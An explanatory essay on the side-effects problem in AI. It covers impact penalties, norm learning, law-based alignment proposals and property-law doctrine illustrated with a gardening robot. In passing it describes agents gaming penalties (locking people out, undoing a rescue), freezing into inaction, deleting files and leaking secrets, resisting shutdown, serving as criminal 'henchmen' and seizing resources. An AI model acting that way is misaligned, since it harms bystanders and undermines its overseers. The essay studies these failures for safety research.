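# Property and legal rights as learnable limits on the side effects of AI

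## What is the side-effects problem?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that acts towards a goal can cause side effects, which are changes that the goal neither includes nor rules out. For example, a cleaning robot may scratch the furniture, and a program that tidies a computer may delete the wrong folder. Some side effects are harmless and a few are welcome. The side-effects problem is how to build an AI that avoids the harmful ones, given that its designers cannot list them all in advance.

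One proposed answer is to have an AI take its limits from law, especially property law, on the grounds that law already records which effects on other people a society will not accept. Computer scientists had earlier looked for a formula that required no knowledge of society. The difficulties they ran into explain much of the interest in rules that people already share.

### The vase

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) gave the standard example in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda on accidents in machine learning. A designer wants a robot to carry a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. The robot learns by reinforcement learning, in which an agent (a system that chooses its own actions) tries to maximize a numerical score called "reward". If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because going around it takes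 longer.

Nobody can list beforehand everything that the robot might damage. If the designer subtracts points for breaking the vase, the robot could still short out the sockets or damage the walls. A goal that covers only one aspect of a large environment implies indifference to the rest, so an agent with that goal may cause major damage for a tiny gain in speed.

An AI system can cause harmful side effects even when its goal is good. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and continued its cleaning cycle, smearing the mess around the house. The owner did want clean floors, but in such cases the machine's model of the world leaves out things that the machine can affect.

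An AI agent working on a computer can damage files, much as a robot can break a vase while doing a chore. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 207 incidents and exploits involving AI agents with access to people's files. In 44% of them, the agent wrote something it should not have, for example by replacing real content with generated data. In 39% it deleted files, and in 17% it leaked secrets such as passwords. In 42% of the reports, the harm extended beyond the project the agent was working on. Because the collection includes only cases that went wrong, these figures don't show how often agents cause damage per task.

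### Putting a price on change

An impact measure is a formula that penalises an AI for changing the world, without being told which changes people mind. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), a team at the AI company DeepMind, set out its general form in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. At each step the agent receives

total reward = r − β · d(s, b)

where:

- r is the reward for the task itself, such as delivering the box;
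- s is the state of the world after the agent has acted;
- b is the baseline, the state of the world against which the measure counts change;
- d is the distance between the two, that is, how much has changed;
- β is a weight that the designer picks, and it sets how much each unit of change costs.

The weight β is there because some tasks require damage, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. With a suitable β, the omelette justifies breaking the eggs, but crossing a room a second or two faster does not justify breaking a vase.

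The result then depends on the choice of d and b. The simplest choice is to count every object that is no longer as it was when the robot started. Suppose the delivery adds 10 points, each delay subtracts 1 point, and β is 3. In the last two rows of the table, a colleague is also about to have lunch, which will change a sandwich, a plate and a cup.

| What the robot does | Reward after delays | Objects changed | Total |
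|---|---|---|---|
| Goes through the vase | 10 | 2 (box, vase) | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Goes round the vase | 9 | 1 (box) | 9 − 3 = 6 |
| Goes round; colleague has lunch | 9 | 4 (box, sandwich, plate, cup) | 9 − 12 = −3 |
| Locks the kitchen door, then goes round | 8 | 2 (box, door) | 8 − 6 = 2 |

The first two rows show that the penalty makes the robot go round the vase; without it, the robot would break the vase to score 10 points instead of 9. But the penalty also takes off 3 points for moving the box, as much as for breaking the vase, even though moving the box is the robot's task. If a cautious designer raises β to 10, the careful delivery scores 9 − 10 = −1. Standing still scores 0, so the robot stands still.

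With the colleague in the room, the robot's best plan is to lock her out of the kitchen, because her lunch would count as change and the robot can prevent it. Researchers call it clinginess when an agent blocks changes that other people make. Amodei and colleagues had warned that an agent with this kind of penalty would resist the actions of everyone around it, and even natural processes.

Krakovna and colleagues, who call this behaviour interference, produced it in a simple simulation. A dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. The agent can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is interference, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Agents penalised for distance from the starting state scored 0 with either of two quite refined distance measures, so the customer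 was worse off than with no penalty.

A better baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had done nothing. The colleague's lunch then happens in both worlds and adds no penalty, so leaving her alone scores 9 − 3 = 6. Locking the door scores 8 − 15 = −7, because the box, the door and the three uneaten or unused lunch items all differ from the baseline. This removes the clinginess in the example but creates a new problem. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that earns reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt before it reaches the end and breaks. Because the vase breaks in the do-nothing world, the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, which brings the world closer to the baseline.

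To prevent this, the agent can compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, instead of comparing its whole history with a world in which it never acted. It is then penalized once for rescuing the vase and gains nothing by breaking it later. But doing nothing can still be a poor baseline. If the driver of a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. An AI driver with this baseline would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it too.

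### Better distances, and where that research stands

Most of the progress between 2018 and 2020 concerned the distance d. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability. For every possible state of the world, the agent compares how easily it could reach that state now with how easily it could have reached it from the baseline, and it is penalised for the average loss. Breaking a vase puts every state with an intact vase out of reach, while moving a chair closes off very little. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) generalised the idea as attainable utility preservation. Its agent has a set of extra goals besides its task and is penalised for any change, up or down, in how well it could pursue them. Increases are penalised too because an agent that avoids shutdown becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. The extra goals can be random, and five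 were enough in small grid-shaped test worlds.

Exact relative reachability takes too much computation to use outside such small worlds, but attainable utility preservation has been tested in a larger one. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied it in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of living cells grow and die. In the task with the most random change, the agent using this method earned 111% of the reward an ordinary agent earned and caused 39% of the side effects. An agent penalized for every difference from the starting state usually earned no reward in that task. In another task, attainable utility preservation removed only a quarter of the side effects, and under a heavy enough penalty the agent stopped moving.

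Amodei and colleagues had also pointed out that the distance depends on how the designer describes the world, which is easy to miss in a game with coloured cells. A spinning fan is constant under one description and constantly changing under another. In a real room, every action shifts air, heat and dust, and a formula that contains no information about people gives no basis for treating a broken vase as worse than a draught.

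The research has since moved into other settings. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses a version of attainable utility preservation as one of five separate goals in a theory of agents that accept correction. This goal ranks above the task and below deference to humans, a working off-switch and truthfulness. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) observe in *Small agents should know what their tools do* that researchers have mostly studied the unwanted effects of language-model agents by testing finished systems. In one benchmark they cite, agents took unsafe actions in 7–33% of runs. Kovalenko and Redchych label every software tool by its effect on the world, from "pure" (changes nothing) to "destructive" (cannot be undone), and train small models to ask before any destructive step. The models learned to do this with familiar tools, but the habit carried over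 only partly to new ones.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) comes closer to the original formula. In its experiment, language-model agents could grant favours that sometimes harmed an absent team, and the researchers added a penalty for that harm. Among favours set up as traps, the share that did harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also became less helpful, granting favours in 70.5% of cases, down from 77.5%. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a way to price the risks of agents' actions. It still compares acting with doing nothing, but counts only changes to items on a contractual list, such as financial ledgers, databases and legal commitments.

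In this recent work, whoever labels a tool, designs an experiment or signs a contract decides beforehand which changes matter. That is workable for an office assistant with 18 tools, but the original problem returns for an agent that may do almost anything, because nobody can list every change that matters.

### Learning values, or learning what not to do

If people cannot write the list, an AI might be able to learn it. In the ambitious version of this idea, called value learning, an AI infers everything people want and acts on it. An AI that knew what everyone cared about would need no separate instruction about vases. It would also allow side effects that people welcome, which an impact measure cannot do. Amodei and colleagues saw this as the real aim, since side effects matter only as a sign of harm to somebody's interests, but in 2016 they thought practical systems of this kind were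 a long way off.

An agent can get part of the information from its surroundings. In 2019, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, and several colleagues developed a method that infers people's preferences from the state a room is in when the agent enters it. If a fragile vase is still whole, people must have taken care not to break it, so the agent should take care too. Krakovna and colleagues thought the approach was promising but expected it to produce clinginess wherever other people are changing things, because it treats the starting state as the way people want the world to be.

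A deeper obstacle to full value learning is that people do not know their own values completely, and philosophers do not agree on what a value is. According to Nayebi's earlier mathematical results, alignment (getting an AI to pursue what people intend) also runs into inherent complexity limits when the set of objectives grows too large, even for agents with unlimited computing power. He concludes that designers should choose a small set of objectives.

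The more modest alternative is to learn only what not to do. Much of this knowledge takes the form of norms, a group's shared rules about what its members must or must not do. Some norms require action, such as helping an injured person in the street, but most forbid something and leave the rest open. Someone who follows an office's norms can still spend the day in many ways.

Shah argued for this alternative in 2019. In his view, an AI does not have to do exactly what people want, because people can keep improving their AI systems as long as no system does enough damage to stop them. He argues that safety research should concentrate on teaching systems what not to do, because catastrophe comes from systems that have not learned this, and ordinary AI research is already making progress on teaching systems what to do.

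Shah's main evidence that norms are easier to learn than values is that people already learn them. Children learn not to litter or take other people's things without being taught a complete theory of the good. Adults rely on the same knowledge when they hire each other. A cleaner's contract doesn't mention vases, but both sides understand that the cleaner must not smash them on purpose. Researchers can also check progress on norms more easily, because anyone can give examples of norms and say whether a system followed them, while nobody can produce a list of human values to check it against.

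Shah suggested two starting points. One is to extend existing methods for inferring preferences. For example, an AI might infer from a clean carpet that people do not walk on it in muddy shoes. The other is research on "ad hoc teamwork", in which an agent joins a team without prior coordination and has to work out how its members behave. If this work succeeded, humans would stay in charge of where the world is going and would use AI as a tool for better decisions and technology.

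He attached several caveats, and they are substantial:

- Norm-following would not give an AI human values. He claimed only that it might be enough to avoid catastrophe.
- He compared it with full value learning, and did not claim that it is easier than other routes to safety such as corrigibility, the design of systems that accept correction and shutdown.
- Current methods train an AI to maximise something. A norm rules out some actions without ranking the others, so it is unclear how to build norms into those methods.
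- Norms differ between places and change over time. Powerful AI would speed up technology, and the norms would have to keep pace.
- If designers freeze the norms into fixed prohibitions, a capable AI is likely to find the closest harmful action that none of them covers, a pattern that Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes.

The case also rests on an analogy between children and machines. Children learn norms, but they do so with human minds, among people who correct them, and with a stake in being accepted. Their success does not show how well a machine would learn norms from data alone. Still, norms do seem easier to learn than values, because a norm has to be simple enough for a whole group to learn, and a person's values do not.

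Shah accepted that written rules and laws are a good place for an AI to start learning norms, but expected that it would still have to infer a lot from how people talk and behave, because reading any rule literally goes wrong in unusual cases.

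## Who has proposed using law as the boundary, and what is the argument?

Several economists, lawyers and computer scientists have given law a larger role than Shah did. The first did so in 2009, when AI systems could understand little of a statute. They all want law to provide something that programmers cannot supply alone, but they differ on what they mean by "law" and what they expect from it.

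### Law in place of shared values

The economist Robin Hanson made the earliest of these arguments in 2009. Most of two dozen experts at a workshop had agreed that future robots must have the right values, and he thought they had missed something more important. He argued that people who have to emigrate look for a country where they can prosper without much fear for their lives or property, rather than choosing one by its inhabitants' answers to a survey of values. Similarly, people deciding which immigrants to admit should want capable, law-abiding people they can trade with, and Hanson argued that the same holds for robots.

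While machines are not vastly more capable than people, Hanson wanted them to be productive partners that settle disputes through law rather than robbery or revolution. Once they are vastly more capable, he expected people to resemble pensioners, with little to sell and savings to protect, so it would matter most that the machines respect human property rights. If the machines also keep the peace among themselves with the same law they apply to people, he expected humans to live comfortably on a small share of a very rich world. He thought values would still matter a little, because newcomers who like the same hiking trails would make the trails more crowded, but that peace and productivity mattered far more.

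Katja Grace, who later co-founded the research project AI Impacts, at first doubted this. She expected law to protect people while AI was about as weak as they are, but not afterwards. Her objection can be written as an inequality. A machine with the power to take someone's property gains by taking it if

V − C > H

where:

- V is what the property is worth to the machine;
- C is the cost of taking it;
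- H is the value of anything the owner might produce with it.

Suppose a field is worth 100 to the machine, seizing it costs 20, and the farmer would produce 30 with it. The machine gains 80 by seizing the field and at most 30 by leaving the farmer alone. As machines become better at using resources, the field's value to the machine rises while the farmer's output stays the same.

Grace later partly changed her mind, because the inequality describes one powerful AI and one person, whereas law works among many. She describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with the victim whenever some members attack others. A machine that robs the farmer then has to contend with everyone else, including other machines, which raises C.

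Grace gave two reasons why such a group might hold together even if its members lack human feelings. Anyone who wants to loot a minority must first win over a majority without being reported, and each member approached has good reason to refuse or inform. Successful looting also sets a precedent, so those who join in must expect some chance of being in the next minority. Compassion and conformity probably help to keep human societies stable too, and machines may not have them. Grace guessed that a lack of compassion would make looting only a little easier to organise.

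On Grace's revised view, a single agent stronger than the rest of the world combined would still be dangerous, because it could ignore the law. A sharp division between people and machines would also be risky, because the powerful could treat it as the natural place for the law to stop. She therefore thought that people would be safer among many different kinds of machines and that a separate legal system for machines would be a terrible idea. On this account, property rights protect people only while enough of the powerful have an interest in upholding them.

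Hanson and this part of Grace's reply deal with theft and revolt, not careless damage. Grace comes much closer to side effects when she argues that if people cannot predict how a capable machine will reach its goal, they cannot know what else it will affect on the way. For example, an AI told to solve a famous open problem in mathematics might seize resources to build more computers, because nobody had told it that people also value being alive. Its makers could teach it all human values or restrict its actions.

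Grace favoured restrictions on an AI over attention to its values, at least for everyone except perhaps its programmer, because outsiders can check restrictions. Society has the same problem with companies. A firm paid to make cheap red paint may pollute the water, and society controls the firm with laws because it cannot inspect the firm's values. It is hard to find out whether the staff had proper toilet breaks, and practically impossible to find out whether the firm's policy on breaks is the best one by everybody's values. Grace allowed that values might matter more if the first advanced AI were so powerful that only its programmer had any say.

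### Filling the gaps in an instruction

In 2018 the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compared an instruction to an AI with an incomplete contract. Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not settle what the parties should do in every situation. People manage with such contracts because law, culture and other outside institutions supply the missing terms. In many countries, for example, a contract to sell coal can bind the parties even if it names no price, because a court will supply a reasonable one.

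The vase robot's reward has a similar gap, which a human employee would fill without being told. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed research into AI that can replicate the mental processes by which people use law and culture to fill such gaps. In their proposal, law, like culture, serves to complete the instruction. An employee who walks round the vase is doing what she understands the employer to have meant, not defying the employer to uphold property law.

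*Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023) develops the idea of law as information in much more detail. A developer cannot state how desirable every action would be in every situation, so training gives an AI only a rough picture of what people prefer. Legal texts can add detail. A decided case describes a situation and an action and gives a verdict, and statutes and regulations do something similar in general terms. Nay therefore treats public law as a knowledge base of values that a society has democratically endorsed. He also wants AI systems to use legal methods such as standards, which let people apply an expectation like reasonable care to circumstances nobody foresaw.

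Nay contrasts this use of law with its more familiar use as a deterrent. He does not assess whether an AI's behaviour is legal, and his main proposal does not require an AI to refuse to break the law. An AI could learn from trespass law that people dislike strangers in their gardens, and apply this where no such law exists.

He prefers law to other sources of information about values because it has an authoritative way of combining people's preferences. Surveys, volunteers who label situations as ethical or unethical, and the beliefs of AI developers all lack one. Researchers can also check what an AI has learned against court opinions or, where no court has ruled, the answers of legal experts.

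### Limits that override the task

Two other proposals use law to define what an AI must not do. In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023) deal only with these prohibitions and leave aside what an AI should achieve. They would require AI systems to respect a minimal set of negative rights, which are rights not to be interfered with. Their examples include the rights to life, property, personal security and freedom from torture. An AI could pursue any goal its owner gave it, as long as it did not violate these rights.

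Bajgar and Horenovsky leave out positive rights, such as a right to health care or a pension, because the state is the natural provider and there is no reason every AI system should have to help. A court or similar body would settle what each right means in practice, and the AI would learn to predict its rulings. They chose general rights over a longer list of specific rules because they want protection that also covers problems nobody has met yet, and regulators usually write specific rules after a problem has appeared.

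In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues start from a different danger, that AI agents will commit crimes for their users. They expect agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer, which includes many crimes. An agent that is merely loyal to its user, which they call an "AI henchman", will commit crimes whenever this serves the user and it thinks it can get away with it. A law-following AI is also loyal, but it refuses illegal orders and doesn't use illegal means to achieve lawful ends.

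O'Keefe and colleagues are most concerned about governments. Human officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders, and a state staffed by AI agents that obey such orders would lose that protection. They put central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law (civil wrongs such as trespass and negligence) ahead of more specialised fields, and do not ask for perfect obedience to every law. They leave open exactly which laws an agent should follow and how much legal risk it may take. They propose that the law place duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights.

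They also explain why they do not rely on punishment after the event. Investigators may find it hard to detect what a sophisticated agent did or to prove that it caused the harm, and a company may be unable to pay damages. Legal immunities often shield governments and officials from lawsuits. For the most dangerous uses, they propose requiring an agent to pass a test of whether it follows the law before anyone may deploy it.

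### Why law and not the developer's values

Someone has to choose any limit beyond "do what the user wants", and at present AI companies mostly do. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of Google's Gemini, whose image generator in early 2024 drew German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse and refused some requests for pictures of white couples. Google had been trying to make the pictures more varied, and critics concluded that the company's staff were imposing their politics on everyone. Whether or not they were right, a very small group of people writes such values into AI, and few of those affected had any part in choosing them.

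Law has a better claim to authority in a democracy, because elected legislatures pass it and independent courts interpret it. O'Keefe and his co-authors add that lawyers largely agree on where to look for the law, whereas philosophers have no such agreement about ethics. They also argue that legal rules tend to be clearer than ethical maxims, and that there is a recognised procedure for settling disagreements about what the rules mean. If developers adopted legal limits, they could safely offer agents with more varied values, which resembles Hanson's tolerance of robots with unfamiliar tastes.

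Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, give the fullest version of this case. They define legal alignment as designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. The definition covers three lines of research:

- using the content of law as a target for an AI's behaviour;
- using legal interpretation to guide an AI's reasoning about unclear rules, including the safety rules that its developer wrote;
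- using legal structures, such as an agent's duty of loyalty to the person it acts for, as patterns for designing AI.

Under the first approach, an AI would follow the rules that would bind a human in its place, whether or not those rules legally apply to machines. For example, an AI building a website would respect copyright. New laws in California and New York slightly resemble this approach, since the dangers they list include AI conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

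Kolt and colleagues also point out that lawmakers and courts have long experience balancing conflicting interests, and that in many settings officials must give reasons for their decisions. The documents AI companies write for their models offer much less help when two principles conflict, although the newer ones are longer and more detailed. Hadfield and O'Keefe are among the paper's 17 authors, so its agreement with their earlier proposals is not independent support.

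The argument from legitimacy depends on how good the political system is. Kolt and his co-authors limit it to democratic societies governed by the rule of law, and even there they describe how lawmaking ideally works. Nay concedes that law partly reflects who has held power, but defends it as the most legitimate source available. The argument shows that a legislature has a better right than a company to decide which harms an AI must avoid, but even a legitimate legislature may have overlooked many of them.

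Bajgar and Horenovsky instead base their argument on agreement among governments. They observe that governments with very different philosophies all protect life, bodily integrity and property to some extent, and they propose building an international system on that overlap without settling why the rights matter. They expect even authoritarian states to join, because no government wants dangerous AI violating human rights in its streets. This is their weakest step, since a government might object to AI that its own police do not control and still welcome AI that violates its opponents' rights.

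Legitimacy justifies using every law that a democratic parliament has enacted, including those no other country shares, while agreement justifies using only the small core of law that nearly all countries have in common, whether or not anyone voted for it.

### Three differences between the proposals

| Proposal | What law does | Which law | What keeps the AI to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Limits conduct | Law acceptable to people and machines, above all property rights | A common interest in keeping the peace; Grace adds enforcement by the majority |
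| Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield | Completes instructions | Law together with culture | Design |
| Nay | Informs the AI about values | Public law, plus legal methods | Design |
| Bajgar and Horenovsky | Limits conduct | Negative rights with wide support | Design, backed by regulation |
| O'Keefe and colleagues | Limits conduct | Core criminal, constitutional and tort law first | Design, backed by liability and testing |
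| Kolt and colleagues | Informs and limits | Left open | Design, alongside regulation |

An agent with one of the impact measures described earlier could use law to decide how heavily to penalise each change. It would then receive a heavy penalty for breaking somebody else's vase and no penalty for moving its owner's box, but a large enough reward could still make it break the vase. If law were a binding limit instead, the agent could not break the vase however large the reward was. It also could not break the vase when that was the only way to reach a child in danger, unless the law contained an exception and the agent recognised it.

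A core of rights is easier to agree on than all law and contains fewer foolish or unjust rules, but it covers fewer side effects. Bajgar and Horenovsky acknowledge that law also protects other things, such as competition and financial stability, and that some unwelcome behaviour harms people without violating their rights.

Whether obedience comes from design or enforcement matters most when nobody is watching. Hanson's law-abiding robot may be what O'Keefe calls a henchman, respecting property because stealing is against its interests. It would stop behaving well if it became strong enough to ignore the other parties, which is the exception Grace allowed. An AI designed to be obedient would still obey, provided its developers had succeeded in making it so. O'Keefe and his co-authors stress that nobody yet knows how to guarantee this. Current methods for making an AI follow its developers'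 intentions often fail, and an AI that does not follow those intentions reliably will not reliably follow the law either.

### The argument as four claims

None of these authors sets out the whole argument that law can solve the side-effects problem. It can be put together from their work as four claims:

1. Law records which impacts a society rejects.
2. That record is simpler and more widely shared than people's full values.
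3. An AI can learn it from text.
4. An AI that stays within it does no unacceptable harm.

Nay's argument depends most on claim 1, because law is useless as a source of information about what people mind if it is inaccurate. Bajgar and Horenovsky need the claim to hold only for violations of the rights they use. Hanson's argument doesn't need it, since a law may keep the peace among parties who value entirely different things.

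Bajgar and Horenovsky's proposal is based on claim 2. O'Keefe and his co-authors need a version of it, namely that people can identify the law and test a legal argument more easily than an ethical one. Grace's point about checking a firm's conduct supports the same idea. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield do not need the claim, because the large body of law and culture they want an AI to draw on is not simple and does not have to be.

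The proposals written after language models became capable rely on claim 3 in some form. O'Keefe and his co-authors are the most confident, because current systems can read and reason about laws written in ordinary language with some reliability. Bajgar and Horenovsky would train an AI on thousands of cases and legal literature, but say that it would also need other sources. Hanson did not explain how a machine would come to know the law.

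Nobody in this group asserts claim 4. Bajgar and Horenovsky call their proposal a partial contribution, O'Keefe and his co-authors deny that following the law will always be enough, and Kolt and his co-authors describe legal alignment as a lower bound. Hanson comes closest when he envisions a long and prosperous retirement for humanity, but people can prosper overall and still suffer considerable damage.

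The reconstruction goes beyond its sources in two other ways. Few of them discuss side effects as such. Grace describes the problem without naming it, and Bajgar and Horenovsky mention software that recommends videos or articles and may push users towards extreme views because this keeps them on a website. Kolt and his co-authors include accidents among the risks that law could reduce, arguing that many accidental harms involve unlawful acts such as negligence. O'Keefe and his co-authors worry mainly about deliberate lawbreaking.

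Hanson is also mostly alone in emphasizing property. Bajgar and Horenovsky treat it as one right among several, and Kolt and his co-authors list property law as one option beside tort law and the law of agency. A case for property law in particular therefore needs support, which these authors do not provide, about how well ownership separates the effects people mind from those they accept.

A weaker version of Claim 4 is that an AI that stays within the law avoids the worst harms. Most of these authors could accept that version, and it does not require the law to be complete. It would make the side-effects problem smaller, but designers would still need another way to deal with lawful damage.

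## How does property law decide which effects count?

A property right is a legal right over a thing, and it holds against everyone. Its core is the right to exclude others from that thing. Under property law, an effect counts if it interferes with someone's right without their consent. The size of the effect matters much less, so a court may punish an interference that leaves no trace and ignore a change that takes away someone's livelihood.

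Suppose that a gardening firm sends a robot to clear a client's overgrown garden. During the day the robot does six things that its instructions did not mention:

- It breaks a vase that belongs to the client.
- It breaks a vase that belongs to the neighbour.
- It takes a short cut across the neighbour's lawn and leaves no mark.
- It makes a lot of noise.
- It works so cheaply that a rival gardener loses customers.
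- It breaks a window of the neighbour's house to reach a child trapped by a fire.

Legal duties apply to people and companies, so the firm would be responsible for what the robot does. The example therefore treats the robot as if it were a human gardener. It follows American common law, which judges develop case by case. Some of the rules differ in other countries.

### Five questions

A lawyer could sort these effects by asking five questions in order:

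1. Whose thing is it? Only the right-holder can complain, and only the right-holder's permission counts.
2. Did the robot interfere with an interest that the law protects? If not, the inquiry ends, however large the loss.
3. Did the right-holder consent?
4. Does an excuse apply, such as an emergency?
5. What does the firm owe? It may owe nothing, the value of the damage, or a punishment on top.

The simplest case is the brambles, which belong to the client. Cutting them down destroys them, but she asked for this and nobody has a complaint. The client also owns the vase, but her permission to cut the brambles does not cover it. If the robot broke the vase deliberately or carelessly, the firm will probably owe her its value, unless she told the robot to throw out everything on the terrace.

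If the client says "never mind that old thing", that settles the matter only for her own vase. She cannot give permission on the neighbour's behalf, even if the neighbour's vase is identical and would break in the same way.

### A snowy field

The lawn is harder to explain because the robot did not damage it. The standard American case on trespass without damage is *Jacque v. Steenberg Homes, Inc.*, which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin decided in 1997.

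Harvey and Lois Jacque were a retired couple who owned about 170 acres. In February 1994 Steenberg Homes had to deliver a mobile home to their neighbour. The only routes were across the Jacques' field or along a private road with a sharp bend, under as much as seven feet of snow. The company asked the Jacques several times for permission to cross, and they refused each time. When the assistant manager asked how much money it would take, Harvey Jacque said it was not a question of money. The company's workers then cut a path through the snow and hauled the home across the field.

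The sheriff's department issued a $30 citation. A jury awarded the Jacques $1 in nominal damages, a token sum that recognises a wrong without a measurable loss, and $100,000 in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. The trial judge struck out the punitive award because Wisconsin courts had not allowed punitive damages without compensation for a proven loss, but the state's Supreme Court restored it.

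The court held that every deliberate trespass to land does actual harm, even if nobody can measure it in money, because the owner loses the right to exclude. It quoted the legal scholar Felix Cohen, who described property as anything that can carry a state-backed label reading "Keep off X unless you have my permission". The judges also asked what would stop the company from deciding it was cheaper to trespass and pay $30 than to obey the law.

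The Jacques refused because in the 1980s they had lost property worth over $10,000 to other neighbours through adverse possession, a rule under which long unauthorised use of land can turn into ownership. A stranger could not have learned this by looking at the field, and an impact measure would record only a path in the snow that disappears in spring. The right to exclude protected the couple without requiring the company to know why they objected.

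The robot's short cut is also a trespass. Misreading the boundary is no defense for the firm, because the movement itself was intentional. A jury probably would not award anything close to $100,000 for an honest mistake, though, because punitive damages are for conduct like Steenberg's defiance.

American courts are usually less strict about movable things than about land. If the robot picks up the neighbour's vase and puts it back undamaged, the neighbour normally has no claim for damages. The law therefore gives a lawn more protection from harmless contact than it gives a vase, although most people would worry more about the vase.

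### Noise and lost trade

The robot's noise also reaches the neighbour's land, but a court would deal with it under nuisance, the part of the law that covers interference with the use and enjoyment of land. *What Happened to Property in Law and Economics?* (Merrill and Smith, 2001) contrasts nuisance, which covers less direct intrusions such as noise and smells, with trespass, which covers visible objects that cross a boundary and carries strict liability. In nuisance cases, courts often weigh the benefits of the activity against the harm, and they may order payment instead of ordering the activity to stop.

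Some activities, such as releasing toxic pollutants, are a nuisance wherever they happen. Others are a nuisance only at certain times or in certain places. Merrill and Smith give the noise of industrial machinery as an example, and the noise of a hedge trimmer is another. Trimming a hedge for an hour on a Tuesday afternoon is almost certainly lawful, but trimming before dawn every day for a month probably is not.

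Lawyers distinguish between rules, which fix the answer in advance, and standards, such as reasonable care. Trespass is close to a rule, while nuisance is mostly a standard. A robot with a good map of property boundaries could avoid trespassing, but it couldn't use the map to work out how much noise is reasonable.

A gardener who loses customers to a firm with a gardening robot has no legal claim if the firm won them with lower prices and without lies or threats. He owns his van and his tools, but he has no right to keep his customers. Owners also often get no compensation when their property loses value. Bell and Parchomovsky (2005) point out that nuisance law protects an owner's use and enjoyment of property but not its value.

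The neighbour can sue over a crossing that caused her no loss, while the rival cannot sue even if he goes bankrupt. One reason for the difference is that a trader with a veto over new competitors could stop anyone else from opening a business. From the rival's lack of a legal claim, an AI could therefore learn only that lawmakers and courts have left him to bear the loss, not that nobody minds it.

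### Emergencies

Breaking the neighbour's window interferes with a protected interest without the neighbour's consent. It is probably still lawful, because necessity can excuse what would otherwise be a trespass.

In *Ploof v. Putnam* (1908), Ploof was sailing on Lake Champlain with his wife and two children when a sudden storm came up, and he tied his boat to a private dock. According to his complaint, the dock owner's servant cast the boat off, and the storm drove it ashore, destroying the boat and injuring the family. The Supreme Court of Vermont held that, if these facts were true, necessity justified mooring at the dock, so the owner could not exclude the boat while the danger lasted, and Ploof could sue him.

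The judges listed other excuses from older cases. A traveller may go around a sudden obstruction in the road by crossing the land beside it, and a person may enter land to save goods from fire or water. Such excuses have special force when life is at stake. The judges cited Mouse's Case, an old English decision about a barge that met a storm while carrying 47 passengers to London. One passenger threw another's casket overboard to lighten the barge, and the English court held that he had acted lawfully.

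A person who is allowed to use someone else's property may still have to pay for damaging it. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), the Supreme Court of Minnesota considered a steamship that was unloading at Duluth when a storm arose, with winds that reached 50 miles per hour. The crew kept the ship tied to the dock and replaced each rope as it wore out. The waves beat the ship against the dock and did $500 of damage. The court found that the crew had acted prudently, but still made the shipowner pay, because the crew had saved the ship by deliberately keeping it where it damaged the dock. Two judges dissented because they thought that the damage was an unavoidable accident and that a dock owner who does business with ships accepts that risk.

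The majority added that the shipowner would have owed nothing if the storm had disabled the ship and thrown it against the dock. This distinction matters for an AI that plans ahead. A robot that trips over the neighbour's vase despite taking proper care has had an accident. A robot that predicts the breakage and carries on because going around would take longer is closer to the crew who kept retying the ropes, even though it did not want to break anything. The crew also had the excuse of an emergency, which the robot lacks because it is only saving a few minutes.

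These cases do not clearly settle who pays for the window, but the robot can break it without waiting for an answer. In Mouse's Case the owner of the casket bore his own loss, but he was on the barge and his life was in danger too. In Vincent the shipowner paid, but he had saved his own ship. The gardening firm gains nothing by rescuing somebody else's child, and the neighbour may gain nothing either if the child is only visiting.

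### A veto or a price

Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, explain why some rights can be overridden for payment and others cannot. They start from conflicts such as one neighbour's wish to make noise and another's wish for silence. The state has to favour one of them, because otherwise the stronger person wins. Calabresi and Melamed call what the favoured side receives an entitlement, and the state then has to choose how to protect it:

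- Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it from the holder at a price the holder accepts. The holder can refuse.
- Under a liability rule, anyone may take or destroy the entitlement if they pay a value that a court or other public body sets. It does not help the holder to say that she would have asked for more.
- Under an inalienability rule, the holder cannot transfer the entitlement even if she wants to, at least in some circumstances.

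The same thing can be protected in all these ways. A private buyer needs the owner's agreement to buy her house, but the government may take it for a public purpose and pay compensation. If the owner is drunk or mentally incompetent, the law may block a sale that she agrees to.

Under a property rule, an AI would have to ask the owner first and accept a refusal, however useful the act would be to its client. Under a liability rule, it could go ahead if the benefit exceeded the cost, but it would have to make sure the owner was paid. Under an inalienability rule, even the owner's consent might not be enough. If a confused client orders a robot to demolish her greenhouse, the robot should not rely on her words alone.

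Most impact measures also penalise damage, but unlike a liability rule, they only lower the agent's score and don't compensate the neighbour whose vase it broke.

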